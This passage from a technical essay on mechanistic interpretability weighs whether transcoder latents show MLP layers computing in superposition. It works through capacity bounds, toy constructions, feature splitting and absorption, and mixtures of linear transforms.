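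The construction for all pairs seems to break this ceiling. With the inputs in superposition, $n$ neurons handle roughly $n^2$ bits, which form about $n^4$ pairs. Shi and colleagues resolve the conflict by noting that "all pairs" is one fixed task, which takes very little information to specify, while Adler and Shavit's ceiling applies to architectures that must be able to learn any list of ANDs. A single trained language model computes only one function, so the ceiling does not strictly apply to it. Adler and Shavit sketch how the result might be extended by showing that training on differently shuffled texts gives different functions, but they don't prove this. Still, much of what a language model learns is arbitrary, such as which surname goes with which sport, and the number of bits in the weights is a natural limit on that kind of knowledge.

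For a layer with 10,000 neurons, a transcoder with 262,144 latents has 26 latents per neuron. Ignoring constants and using base-2 logarithms, the ceiling is about 7.5 million functions, 29 times the number of latents. The construction for an arbitrary list would take $512 \times 18 = 9{,}216$ neurons, which just fits, but it needs several layers of that width and an MLP layer has only one layer of neurons. The weights would need to hold about 4.7 million bits, and the layer has 50 million weights if the model's vector has 2,500 dimensions.

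The theory therefore allows every latent to be a separate function of the layer. But it also allows the layer to compute only 10,000 functions, or ten, because it gives only an upper limit. The widest Gemma 3 270M transcoder also has 262,144 latents but imitates only 2,048 neurons, which lowers the limit to about 380,000 functions. That is close enough to the number of latents for the ignored constants to matter.

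The number of functions active at once is a tighter constraint. In the example with 1,000 bits, 15 active bits make 105 ANDs true, and 105 is a typical L0 for a transcoder. The average error for a pair with only one active bit is then 0.7, too close to 1 for a reliable reading. Adler and Shavit's construction reduces this problem for bits that take part in only a few ANDs. It gives each AND its own random set of neurons and connects the AND's two bits to that set, so a bit in few ANDs connects to fewer neurons.

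*Circuits in Superposition 2* derives a similar limit for whole circuits that run through several layers. If each circuit is $d$ neurons wide, the large network has $D$ neurons per layer and $z$ circuits are active at a time, the number of circuits that fit is roughly

$$T_{\max} \approx \frac{D^2}{z^2 d^2}$$

With 10,000 neurons per layer and circuits two neurons wide, the formula allows 250,000 circuits if ten are active at once. If a hundred are active, it allows only 2,500, half as many as would fit if each circuit had its own neurons. The formula requires the error to be small for every circuit on every input, and the limit is looser if errors need only be small on average. Even so, a model with an L0 in the hundreds is not obviously sparse enough for its circuits to share neurons heavily.

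*Rotations in superposition* tested a version of this scheme with hand-coded weights and found that it works when $T(d/D)^2$ is below about 0.004. Superposition means that the circuits have more neurons in total than the layer, or $Td > D$. Both conditions can hold only if $D$ is more than about 250 times $d$. The networks in the test were small enough to run on a laptop, so they allowed little superposition. If the same threshold applied to a layer of 10,000 neurons, circuits four neurons wide could have about ten times as many neurons in total as the layer.

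### The argument from memorised facts

The theorems show what is possible. Researchers who think that language models actually compute in superposition often point to how many facts these models have learned. GPT-2 has learned many facts about people called Michael, such as Michael Jordan and Michael Phelps. It cannot attach all of them to the token "Michael", because the token's vector has room for perhaps 30 to 100 active features. It must use the context to look up the facts it needs. To complete "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", it has to combine "Michael", "Jordan" and "sport" to get "basketball", which is an AND operation. Interpretability researchers generally think that MLP layers compute these ANDs. If a model has learned more facts than it has MLP neurons, the argument goes, it must compute more ANDs than it has neurons.

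A rough count of bits supports the argument. *Progress report on a Toy Model Of Memorization* (2025) reports that a small network that learned a random table of bits had a capacity of about two bits per parameter, with the solution spread fairly evenly across the neurons. A neuron in GPT-2 small has 768 reading weights and 768 writing weights, so at the same rate it could hold about 3,000 bits. Picking one answer out of a million takes only about 20 bits, so a neuron devoted to a single fact would leave unused nearly all of its capacity, which training would likely use.

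The step from facts to functions is weaker, partly because the facts may be spread over many layers. GPT-2 small has 12 MLP layers of 3,072 neurons each, or 36,864 neurons in total. If the model could recall 30,000 facts, that would be nearly ten times the number of neurons in one layer, but fewer than the number in the whole model. For the claim to hold of a single layer, that layer must look up more than 3,072 separate things.

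Because facts share structure, one function can also store many of them. A neuron that activates for fifty basketball players and promotes the word "basketball" stores fifty facts but computes one function. A transcoder might well use a separate latent for each player.

Attention can do part of the lookup too. An early MLP layer could recognise "Michael" followed by "Jordan" and write several of Jordan's attributes into the vector at once. When the word "sport" appears later, an attention layer could fetch the relevant attribute. The MLP layer would then need only one AND for ten facts about Jordan, and the number of functions would depend on how many people the model recognises.

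*Computation in superposition* also describes a more surprising exception for the name-recognition task, a network that memorises any number of name pairs with two neurons. Each first name gets its own score and the matching last name gets the opposite score, such as +2 for "Peyton" and −2 for "Manning". The neurons compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(u)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-u)$, where $u$ is the sum of the two scores. For a correct pair, both neurons are zero. For any other pair, one is active and counts as evidence against a match.

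In *Computation in superposition*, a six-neuron network trained on the task used a mixture of the two-neuron method and the shared groups. The two-neuron method works only if no name appears in more than one pair, and its output shows only whether a pair is valid. It cannot replace the lookup, because a model has to identify the person to answer "basketball". But it does show that a network can memorise more facts than it has neurons without superposition.

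There is little direct evidence about how real models perform the lookup. According to a comment on *Rotations in superposition*, a single first-layer neuron in GPT-2 small detects whether the model has stored information about the entity, and so controls whether the lookup happens. Researchers at Google DeepMind tried to reverse-engineer the lookup itself and failed. Heavily shared neurons would make this difficult, but so would many other mechanisms.

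The argument is strongest for early layers that combine the tokens of names and phrases. A large model could plausibly recognise more of these combinations than such a layer has neurons, and the combinations are too arbitrary to share much structure.

### What this view predicts

If the latents are functions of the layer, two transcoders trained on that layer with different random seeds should find latents with matching encoders and decoders. Some latents may not match if the dictionaries are too small to hold every function. If a layer computed 499,500 equally useful functions and each transcoder had room for 262,144 of them, about half the latents would match by chance. The real overlap should be higher, because training favours functions that are often active or have large effects, and it should grow as the dictionaries get wider.

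Widening a dictionary should mostly add missing functions. The old latents should remain, with roughly the same activations, and the new ones should account for output that the narrower transcoder failed to explain. Once the dictionary has a latent for every function, the number of distinct latents should stop growing. Hänni and colleagues estimate that a network can store and compute with roughly $D^2$ features for a $D$-dimensional vector, and they recommend scaling dictionaries accordingly. By that estimate, continued growth at today's widths would be only weak evidence against the view.

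On this view, each latent should depend on a group of neurons that overlaps with the groups for many unrelated latents. Hänni and colleagues expect that in a network that makes heavy use of superposition, few sparse features will depend on only one or a few neurons. It is less clear how large the groups should be. *Circuits in Superposition 2* requires each circuit to use a small fraction of the neurons. The trained toy network in *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) learned a sparse code over shared neurons for each function, but those in *Compressed Computation* (2025) learned dense circuits. The sparse MLP trained on the children's-story model is a partial counterexample to the predicted overlap, since about 29% of its latents wrote in nearly the same direction as a single neuron.

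Interventions on the original model are a sharper test. In the example with 10,000 neurons, each neuron reads about 50 bits, so it takes part in about 1,225 ANDs. Switching off one neuron should weaken each of those ANDs by about 4% and eliminate none. Switching off all 25 neurons behind one AND should eliminate that AND, weaken others that share a bit with it by about 5%, and leave the rest almost unchanged. If each neuron instead computed one function, switching it off would remove that function and all the latents that a transcoder had split it into. If the layer computes in superposition, its Jacobian should also look noisier than the transcoder's, because an active neuron responds to every bit it reads, whichever function is in use.

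Computation in superposition also needs some form of error correction. Interference from one layer becomes noise in the input of the next, where the weights of every inactive circuit can pass it on. In the analysis of *Circuits in Superposition 2*, the largest errors therefore appear only from the second layer onwards, so experiments on one-layer networks miss them. To control the noise, later layers must suppress small disturbances while still responding to real features.

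Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, looked for this behaviour in six language models. They changed the residual stream at an early layer and measured the effect near the end of the model. Small changes had little effect until they reached a certain size. The experiment compared changes along one candidate feature direction, such as the difference between "he" and "she" sentences, with changes along a mixture of two. After rescaling so that each pure direction takes effect at size 1, an even mixture takes effect at size

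$$2^{\,1/2 - 1/p}$$

where $p$ is an exponent fitted to the data. If $p$ is 2, the mixture works as well as the pure directions and the model gives neither special treatment. A higher value means that the model is more sensitive to the pure directions.

In Gemma-2-9B, $p$ averaged 2.42 for directions built from contrasting prompts, so an even mixture of two directions had to be about 6% larger than either one alone to take effect. The average was 2.28 for SAE decoder directions and between 2.03 and 2.05 for three kinds of control direction. The result for contrasting prompts held in all six models. In a toy network with known features and built-in error correction, $p$ was between 3 and 3.4, and it fell towards 2 as the tested directions moved away from the true ones. The modest values in language models could therefore reflect imperfect guesses at the features.

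This is the most direct test so far of one of the theory's predictions about language models, and the controls make chance an unlikely explanation. But the effect builds up over dozens of layers, including attention layers, so it doesn't show how many functions any one MLP layer computes. A model that stored features in superposition but computed each with its own neuron would also benefit from error correction. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim add that the insensitivity to small changes might be a general robustness acquired in training, or a tendency to pull unusual activations back towards familiar ones.

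## The view that only the representation is in superposition

One can accept that a model's vectors hold more features than they have dimensions and still doubt that its MLP layers compute more functions than they have neurons. On this view, the transcoder's latents represent features in the vectors entering and leaving the layer, and we could infer almost nothing from the number of latents about how much the layer computes.

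### Five features and four neurons

Suppose an input has five binary features, exactly one of which is on at a time, and a model stores them in two dimensions. Feature $i$ has the direction

$$v_i = (\cos 72^\circ i,\ \sin 72^\circ i), \qquad i = 0, \dots, 4$$

so the five directions form a regular pentagon. Elhage and colleagues found this arrangement in small trained networks. Now add a layer with four ReLU neurons, one for each half of each axis. If $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the unit vectors along the axes, the layer computes

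$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \big[\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1)\big]e_1 + \big[\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_2)\big]e_2 = x$$

Each neuron is nonlinear, but the nonlinearities cancel and the layer returns its input unchanged.

A transcoder can imitate this layer with five latents, each of which writes along its own $v_i$ and has the activation

$$z_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(2\,v_i\cdot x - 1)$$

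When feature $i$ is on, $v_i \cdot x$ is 1 and the latent's activation is 1. When a neighbouring feature is on, $v_i \cdot x$ is about 0.31, and when either of the other two is on, it is about −0.81, so the latent stays at zero in both cases. The output is exactly right on all five inputs. The original layer has 1.8 active neurons on average, and their activations add up to 1.26, compared with one active latent with an activation of 1. A sparsity penalty would therefore favour the five latents over a copy of the four neurons.

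The construction also works with many more than five latents for the four neurons. For example, a hundred directions spaced 3.6° apart fit in the plane. Neighbouring directions then have a dot product of 0.998, so the latents need a much steeper response, such as $\mathrm{ReLU}(507\,v_i\cdot x - 506)$. A TopK transcoder with $k = 1$ doesn't need the steeper response, because the latent with the largest $v_i \cdot x$ is always the right one. Either way, the transcoder has 25 latents per neuron and an FVU of zero, although the layer still computes nothing nonlinear.

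The transcoder differs from the layer only on unusual inputs. If features 0 and 2 are both on, their directions sum to a short vector pointing along $v_1$. The layer passes this vector on unchanged. In the transcoder, only the latent for feature 1 is active, although feature 1 is off, and the output is less than half as long as it should be. Shortening an ordinary input by 10% shortens the layer's output by 10% and the five-latent transcoder's output by 20%, while the output of the transcoder with a hundred steep latents falls to zero. This may partly explain why the larger dictionaries of Ameisen and colleagues fitted better but propagated perturbations slightly less faithfully, although their transcoders imitated far more complicated layers than this one.

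The same idea could explain why real transcoders are sparse. Pythia-410M's vector has 1,024 dimensions, so passing it through unchanged would take 2,048 of the layer's 4,096 neurons, one for positive values and one for negative values of each dimension. About 1,024 of them would be active on every token. If the vector held 44 active features, a transcoder could still describe the layer with roughly 44 latents. Its sparsity would come from the features in the input, and the neurons would be densely active because their reading directions don't line up with those features. Shi and colleagues note in their survey that neurons can respond to several unrelated features even when the feature directions are all at right angles, if those directions are rotated away from the neurons.

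A transcoder for a layer that returns its input is an SAE. For any other linear layer, it is an SAE whose decoder vectors have been multiplied by the layer's matrix. The Pythia-410M transcoder and the SAE that Dunefsky and colleagues matched to it gave almost the same prediction loss at a similar L0, which fits this picture. But similar losses don't show that the layer is linear, because an SAE on the layer's input leaves the original layer in place, whether or not that layer is linear.

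### A separate path for the linear part

If the latents mostly describe features that pass through the layer linearly, adding a linear path to the transcoder should make the latents unnecessary. A skip transcoder adds this path as the term $W_{\text{skip}}\,x$.

In the pentagon, $W_{\text{skip}}$ can be the identity matrix. The fit is then perfect with every latent at zero, however many directions the plane contains.

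Researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit AI lab, proposed skip transcoders for a slightly different reason. A ReLU layer usually responds to small changes along many independent directions, while a transcoder responds along only as many directions as it has active latents. The skip connection removes this limit. The researchers trained SAEs, transcoders and skip transcoders on the same models and data, and scored each latent by how well a written explanation of it predicts where it is active. Transcoder latents were more interpretable than SAE latents. Adding the skip connection reduced the reconstruction error and left interpretability about the same.

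McDougall and colleagues found a similar improvement in Gemma 3. At a given L0, skip connections lowered the FVU of both single-layer and cross-layer transcoders. They also produced more compact attribution graphs, which map how latents influence a particular prediction. When tested on a prompt that introduces an organisation's abbreviation, transcoders with skip connections needed fewer latents to account for a given share of the influence on the prediction.

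Ordinary transcoders therefore use some of their latents for linear behaviour, and part of their surplus is like the pentagon's. But the same results count against the strongest version of this view. If Gemma's MLP layers were linear, the skip term alone would fit them perfectly, with an L0 of zero. The skip transcoders still need active latents, and they fit better when more are active.

Researchers don't need a transcoder to study how much a linear path could absorb. *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?* (2026) uses least squares to fit the best linear map from an MLP layer's inputs to its outputs, which has an exact solution and needs no training. The layer's linear recoverability is the share of the output's variance that this map explains on new text. The paper concludes that this share is learned and doesn't follow from the architecture, so a skip connection may explain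 much more of one layer's output than of another's. To study the remainder, the paper adds a few products of linear functions of the input, which are useful here because the AND of two bits is their product. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026) measures the effect on the whole model. It fits a linear map to each layer on 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, replaces the layer with the map, and measures how much worse the model predicts held-out text.

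But a linear map can fit neurons well even when they behave nonlinearly. A ReLU neuron with no bias, whose input before the ReLU follows a bell curve centred on zero, is off half the time, yet the best linear fit explains about 73% of the variance of its activation. A skip connection would absorb that same 73%. The linear path can therefore take over part of a nonlinear computation, so the amount it absorbs doesn't measure how much of the layer was linear.

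The absorbed part may also not matter to the model. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* tested replacements for MLP layers that were built from each layer's own most active neurons. It found that adding terms such as a skip connection improved the reconstruction but did not bring the predictions closer to the original model's.

### What the remaining latents can show

Once the linear path has fit everything it can, the remaining latents describe something nonlinear. Each latent need not be a nonlinear function of the layer, as a richer example shows.

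Suppose a model knows a thousand animals and stores each as a vector of fifty attributes, such as size and furriness. The text mentions one animal at a time. A layer with 100 neurons applies two nonlinear functions to each attribute; for size, one neuron might detect unusually large animals and the other unusually small ones. The layer computes 100 functions with 100 neurons, so it does not compute in superposition.

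A transcoder can imitate this layer with a thousand latents, one for each animal. If the animals' vectors all have the same length, each has a larger dot product with itself than with any other, so a latent with a suitable threshold responds only to its own animal. (This assumption is plausible because language models rescale the input of an MLP layer to a roughly constant length.) The latent then writes the layer's output for that animal. The transcoder matches the layer exactly with only one latent active at a time, whereas several of the layer's neurons may be active for a large, furry animal.

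Adding a skip connection changes what the latents write, but not necessarily how many there are. Each latent now writes the layer's output for its animal minus the linear part. In general this is still nonzero for every animal, so a thousand latents remain, ten per neuron. Their meanings are correct and easy to understand, and their effects are nonlinear, but the layer still computes only 100 functions.

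Copies of the 100 neurons would also fit perfectly, but more latents would be active per token, so training for sparsity would favor the latents for the thousand animals. The construction is a lookup table, and it works for any layer as long as the inputs are few enough to list and only one occurs at a time. Real inputs combine many features at once, so a real transcoder can't be a pure lookup table. But the latents in the example only need to pick out something common in the text, and the layer doesn't determine what that is.

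The skip transcoder results therefore show that MLP layers have nonlinear effects that a sparse dictionary can capture, with latents about as interpretable as before. But they can't show that the number of remaining latents equals the number of nonlinear functions.

### Features of the activations and features of the model

Researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, have described this problem in general terms. They distinguish features of the activations, which help to describe the statistical structure of a model's vectors, from features of the model, which its own computations use. They argue that a method that studies one layer's vectors in isolation is likely to find features of the activations, which are easy to mistake for features of the model.

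One of their examples is a model that takes two numbers, $x$ and $y$, and treats them as independent. In the training data, the pairs happen to lie on a complicated curve, so the curve will be visible in the activations. A sparse dictionary will divide it into many short segments, with a latent for each, even though the model makes no use of the curve.

In another example, a model represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and its later layers read colour and shape separately. The natural dictionary has four latents, for blue, red, square and circle, with two active at a time. A dictionary with one latent for each combination also has four latents, but only one is active at a time, so it incurs a lower sparsity penalty. A researcher who found a latent for blue squares might take it for an AND of "blue" and "square", even though the model had never combined the two.

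The count can be much higher in larger examples. With 100 colours and 100 shapes, the separate dictionary needs 200 latents and the combined one needs 10,000. But the combined dictionary is sparser only if few objects are present at once. If ten colours and ten shapes are active together and every combination counts as present, the combined dictionary has 100 active latents and the separate one has 20. The Apollo researchers make the same point and say that a well-tuned SAE would learn the separate features in that case. They add that the model may not use the sparser description.

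Several people objected when the Apollo researchers published the argument. One objection was that latents for blue squares and red squares still contain the right information, only divided differently. Anyone interested in what the model has learned about blue things can add up the effects of the blue latents. The Apollo researchers answered that the same defence works for individual neurons, which describe the activations perfectly and also contain everything the model uses, if combined correctly. The objection is still reasonable for purposes such as monitoring, where it is enough to know which concepts are present. It helps less with counting functions, because the count depends on how the information is divided.

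Others suggested testing latents with interventions. If changing the activations along a latent's direction changes the model's behaviour in the expected way, the model presumably uses that direction. This is evidence, but it is coarse, because a direction that is only close to one of the model's own features will also have an effect. A successful intervention therefore can't easily distinguish such a direction from the feature itself.

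This argument applies somewhat less to transcoders than to SAEs. The Apollo researchers say transcoders use more of the model's structure because they connect the activations at two places. One commenter objected that this isn't enough, using the pentagon example with a curve in place of the five points. If an MLP layer merely rotates the plane containing the curve, a transcoder will still divide the curve into segments and predict each rotated segment from the original one. The researchers agreed that ordinary transcoders have this weakness.

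A model also may not have a single set of features. In the animal example, a circuit that uses size would have a small connection to each of the thousand animal latents, so it would be much simpler to describe in terms of attributes. Another circuit could read the same vector but store a fact about cats, which would be simpler to describe in terms of animals.

### What a random layer makes readable

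The examples so far concern latents for things the layer doesn't compute. A layer can also make available functions that nobody designed and no later layer needs. Hänni and colleagues prove that a wide enough ReLU layer with random weights makes the AND of every pair of sparse input bits readable by a linear map. Unlike their designed construction, this doesn't require specially chosen weights.

Let $w_{ik}$ be the weight with which neuron $i$ reads bit $k$, drawn at random from a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1. There are no biases, so with two bits on, the neuron's activation is the ReLU of the sum of two weights. To read the AND of bits $k$ and $l$ from $n$ neurons, add up the activations with a sign that depends on whether the two weights agree:

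$$r_{kl} = \frac{4.28}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{sign}(w_{ik}\,w_{il})\;a_i$$

If bit $k$ is on and bit $l$ is off, the activations don't depend on the weights for $l$. The signs are then equally likely to be positive or negative whatever the activation, so the sum is close to zero. The same happens if both bits are off. If both are on, neurons whose two weights have the same sign have an average activation of about 0.80, compared with 0.33 for neurons whose weights have opposite signs. The terms therefore don't cancel, and the factor of 4.28 scales their sum to 1.

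With 1,000 bits, 10,000 neurons and two bits on, the readout is about 1 for the correct pair and about 0 for every other pair, with a typical error of 0.04. The untrained layer has 499,500 readable ANDs, as many as the designed layer of the same size. The scale factor depends on the number of bits that are on, and the theorem keeps that number fixed.

Being able to read a concept from a model's activations is therefore weak evidence that the model uses it. Hänni and colleagues suggest that this could explain why Samuel Marks found that linear probes can read the XOR of arbitrary concepts (one or the other, but not both) from language models. They also warn that even a direction that explains 80% of the variance of a concept may play no part in what the model does, and advise caution about how many SAE features a model uses. A direction with a clear meaning isn't necessarily one the model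 uses either. Shi and colleagues cite work by Bolukbasi and others, who found coherent patterns in the texts that most strongly activate random directions about as often as in the texts that most strongly activate trained neurons.

In one sense, a random layer computes its 499,500 ANDs, since they are nonlinear functions of the input and the layer makes them linearly available. But the case for computation in superposition requires training to have selected their effects, which has not happened in a random layer. Shi and colleagues call for evidence about the model's later behaviour. They say an explanation should connect a feature to the transformation that produces it and to the computation that depends on it.

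### The reply from prediction

Those who think the layer computes the latents' functions have a partial answer. A transcoder must predict the layer's output from its input, which is harder than describing either one. If the input holds a feature that no neuron reads, an SAE on the input may well have a latent for it. Such a latent would not help a transcoder, because the feature does not affect the output. A transcoder latent also has to detect from the input when to write, unlike a latent of an SAE on the output. This rules out the accounts on which latents describe only the input or only the output.

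It doesn't exclude accidental functions, such as the ANDs of a random layer. Suppose that layer's neurons also write in random directions, and two bits are on. A linear path that reproduces the effect of each bit alone leaves a remainder whose squared length is about 18% of the output's. This remainder differs for every pair, so a transcoder could reduce its error with latents for the pairs common in the data. These latents would predict a real part of the output, even though no later layer used it.

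The reply also doesn't rule out the linear account. A linear layer carries every feature it reads from input to output, so predicting the output is no harder than describing the input. Each latent in the pentagon detects its feature correctly and writes exactly what the layer writes for that feature. Discovering that the layer computes nothing would require adding a skip connection, or turning on two features at once and comparing the layer's response with the transcoder's.

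## The view that one computation is split into many latents

A layer can compute something nonlinear and still compute far fewer functions than its transcoder has latents. People who hold this view accept that the latents reflect what the layer does, but think many of them are fragments of the same function. If a layer with 3,000 neurons computed 2,000 functions and its transcoder split each one into ten pieces, there would be 20,000 latents and no computation in superposition.

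### Why sparsity favours narrow latents

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, looked for latents that detect the first letter of a word in SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 2B. In an example of feature splitting, one SAE had two latents for the letter L, one active on words starting with a lowercase l and the other on words starting with a capital. A classifier using both latents recognised L words significantly better than one using only the better latent.

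Training for sparsity favours splitting one computation into many latents for the same reason that it favours a latent for blue squares over separate latents for colour and shape. A dictionary with one latent for each of the 26 letters and one for each case has 28 latents, two of which are active on each word. A dictionary with a latent for every combination has 52, but only one is active on each word. If the features' directions are at right angles and the decoder vectors have length 1, the first dictionary has two activations of 1 and the second has a single activation of $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$. The second therefore has half the L0 and a 29% lower L1 penalty, with the same output. So if a layer had 28 neurons, one for each letter and each case, training for sparsity would favour a transcoder with 52 latents.

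In feature absorption, a general latent develops exceptions. Chanin and colleagues found a latent that is active on most words starting with S but not on "short". A latent for "short" is active on that word instead, and its decoder vector includes some of the "starts with S" direction. When they removed that direction from the decoder vector, switching off the "short" latent no longer had much effect on how well the model named the word's first letter.

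They reproduced absorption in a toy experiment with four features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. They then made a feature active on 5% of inputs occur only alongside one active on 25%. The common feature's latent stayed off whenever the rarer feature was present, and the rarer feature's latent wrote both directions. For these two features, absorption lowers the average number of active latents from 0.30 to 0.25 and the average L1 penalty from 0.30 to about 0.27.

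Absorption changes what latents seem to compute, though it doesn't add latents by itself. In a transcoder, a latent for "starts with S, except for *short*" would look like a function that combines two conditions, even if the layer had a separate neuron for each.

*C$^{2}$R* (2026) proves a more general result about SAEs: at equal reconstruction quality, both the L1 penalty and TopK favour splitting and absorption over latents that match the underlying features. The measurements on Gemma fit this. SAEs with a low L0 tended to have first-letter latents that were seldom wrong but missed many words, while those with a high L0 tended to have latents that caught more words but were wrong more often. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and concluded that changing the width or sparsity would not be enough to remove it.

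Transcoders use the same penalties and behave similarly. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a latent that was active on all of them, but found only latents that were active on some. The latents seemed to become less general as the dictionary grew.

### Adding two digits

An example from arithmetic shows how large the surplus can become. Suppose a layer adds two digits modulo 10, which means it keeps only the last digit of the sum, so 6 + 9 gives 5. Let the input and output represent each digit as one of ten evenly spaced points on a circle. The digit $a$ has the angle $\alpha = 36^\circ a$ and the coordinates $(\cos\alpha, \sin\alpha)$, and $b$ has the angle $\beta = 36^\circ b$ on a second circle.

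A transcoder can treat this as a lookup table, with one latent for each pair of digits $i$ and $j$:

$$z_{ij} = 10\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\cos(\alpha - 36^\circ i) + \cos(\beta - 36^\circ j) - 1.9\big)$$

Each cosine is the dot product of the input with a fixed direction, so this is an ordinary latent. If both digits match, the cosines add up to 2 and the activation is 1. Otherwise, the sum is at most 1.81 and the latent stays at zero. Each latent writes the point for its own answer. The table needs 100 latents, with one active at a time.

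The layer itself can manage with far fewer units, because the angle of the answer is the sum of the two angles. For 6 + 9, that is 216° + 324° = 540°, which is the same direction as 180°, the angle for 5. With $C = \cos\alpha + \cos\beta$ and $S = \sin\alpha + \sin\beta$, the coordinates of the answer are

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \tfrac12\big(C^2 - S^2\big) - \tfrac12(\cos 2\alpha + \cos 2\beta)$$

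$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \tfrac14\big[(C+S)^2 - (C-S)^2\big] - \tfrac12(\sin 2\alpha + \sin 2\beta)$$

If the input also holds the doubled angles, the last term in each line is linear, and the only nonlinear operations are four squares. *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (2025) approximates each square with eight ReLU units and uses four more units for the linear terms, for a total of 36. The result is within 0.1 of the correct point, while the points for neighbouring digits are 0.62 apart.

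For numbers modulo 100, the table grows to 10,000 latents. The circular method needs more accurate squares, but 16 units per square are enough, for a total of 68 units. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the general point that shared wave-like features can represent the whole addition table, so its entries need not be independent.

Several of the 36 units are active on almost every input, while the table uses one latent at a time. The table also has the lowest possible L1 penalty. If decoder vectors have length 1, the activations must add up to at least the length of the output, which is 1 here, and the table's single activation is 1. A sparsity penalty would therefore favour 100 latents for a layer that needs only 36 neurons.

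Some language models seem to use circular codes. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models represent numbers on a generalised helix, which combines circles with a straight line for size. They propose that the models add by rotating these codes, as on a clock. *Arithmetic in the Wild* studied Llama 3.1 8B, in which researchers have traced arithmetic to 28 neurons. To work out which month comes six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 to February. The features it uses for the sum have periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit ordinary decimal addition, and it uses the same features for several tasks.

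The latents in Claude 3.5 Haiku look more like the lookup table. Ameisen and colleagues traced how the model completes "calc: 36+59=" and found three main routes. One works out the answer's last digit, and the other two estimate its size with different precision. The last-digit route includes a latent for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which activates latents for sums ending in 5. When the researchers reversed the latents for the final 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9. When they reversed the latents for the final 9, it answered 91, although the same logic would give 92.

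Lindsey, Chen and colleagues later criticized these latents in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, writing that transcoders "shatter" a model's computation into very small pieces. They consider the lookup table accurate in a sense, but think it misses important structure and is very inefficient. They expect that capturing all of a model's computation this way would take an astronomical number of latents, with many more parameters than the model itself. However, the evidence for circular addition comes from other models, so it is only an inference that Haiku's latents are fragments of such a method.

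### Continuous quantities

The addition table has a fixed number of entries, but a transcoder can keep dividing a continuous quantity such as temperature into smaller ranges.

Suppose a layer uses ten smooth neurons to compute $x^2$ for inputs between −1 and 1. (The Apollo researchers use a similar layer as an example in *activation space interpretability may be doomed*.) A TopK transcoder with $k = 1$ can imitate it with latents of the form

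$$z_t = 2tx - t^2 = x^2 - (x - t)^2$$

where each latent has its own value of $t$ and all of them write in the same direction. The latent whose $t$ is closest to $x$ has the largest activation, so it is the one the transcoder keeps, and the error is $(x-t)^2$. With $n$ evenly spaced latents, the largest error is $1/n^2$. Ten latents give an error of up to 0.01 and a hundred give up to 0.0001. More latents always improve the fit, although the layer computes one function with ten neurons.

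Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, studied this splitting in SAEs for features whose values lie on a curve or surface (a manifold). When they trained SAEs on points from a circle, the latents divided it into arcs, and the loss kept falling slowly until there were dozens of latents. The risk is that a wide dictionary will use its extra latents to divide common features more finely and never represent the rare ones.

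Their model of this trade-off treats training as a choice of how many latents $n_i$ to give each feature $i$. It minimises

$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i), \qquad \sum_i n_i = N$$

where $p_i$ is how often the feature occurs, $L_i$ is the loss on it and $N$ is the width of the dictionary. Suppose that $p_i$ falls as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$ from common to rare features and that each loss falls as $n^{-\beta}$. If $\beta$ is greater than $\alpha$, the number of features found grows in proportion to $N$. If $\beta$ is smaller, it grows only as

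$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.2$, for example, a dictionary with 100 times as many latents finds about 40 times as many features. In one of their simulations, where only the most common feature was continuous, a dictionary with 100 million latents found 3 million features, and the other 97 million latents divided up the continuous feature.

It is unclear whether real dictionaries behave like this. Michaud and colleagues found that this depends heavily on the feature's shape. SAEs used thousands of latents for some shapes, but when the points also varied in their distance from the centre, the loss levelled off early and the SAEs did not divide the shape. They don't know enough about the frequencies or shapes of features in language models to say which case applies.

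Experiments on language models do show some splitting. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that Llama 3.1 8B represents ages, temperatures, days and colours along smooth curves or surfaces. An SAE can represent such a shape with a few latents that act as shared coordinates, or with many that each cover a small region. In tests on artificial data, SAEs with very few active latents broke the shapes into pieces, those with a moderate number used shared coordinates, and those with more had redundant latents. The SAEs for Llama had a mixture of shared and local latents. Goodfire, where many of the researchers are based, gives temperature as an example in its summary of the work, *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, with one latent for cold weather at one end of the curve and another for extreme heat at the other.

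### Sparse mixtures of linear transforms

If transcoders split computations because each latent can write in only one direction, a dictionary of richer units should need fewer of them. Lindsey and colleagues tested this with a sparse mixture of linear transforms, or MOLT. Like a transcoder, a MOLT learns to predict an MLP layer's output from its input, but it has the form

$$f(x) = \sum_t \phi(e_t\cdot x - b_t)\;U_t V_t\,x$$

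Here $\phi$ is a nonlinear function such as a ReLU. The vector $e_t$ and threshold $b_t$ determine when transform $t$ is active, much as an encoder vector does for a latent. An active transform multiplies the input by the matrix $U_tV_t$, whereas an active latent writes a fixed vector. The matrix has a low rank, so it reads and writes along only a few directions. The sparsity penalty applies to each activation multiplied by the size of its matrix.

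A MOLT could add digits modulo 10 with ten transforms. Each would be active for one value of $b$ and would rotate the code for $a$ by $b$ steps around the circle. For example, the transform for $b = 9$ would turn 6 into 5 and 7 into 6. It would replace ten latents in the table, one for each value of $a$. Only one transform would be active at a time, so the MOLT would be as sparse as the table.

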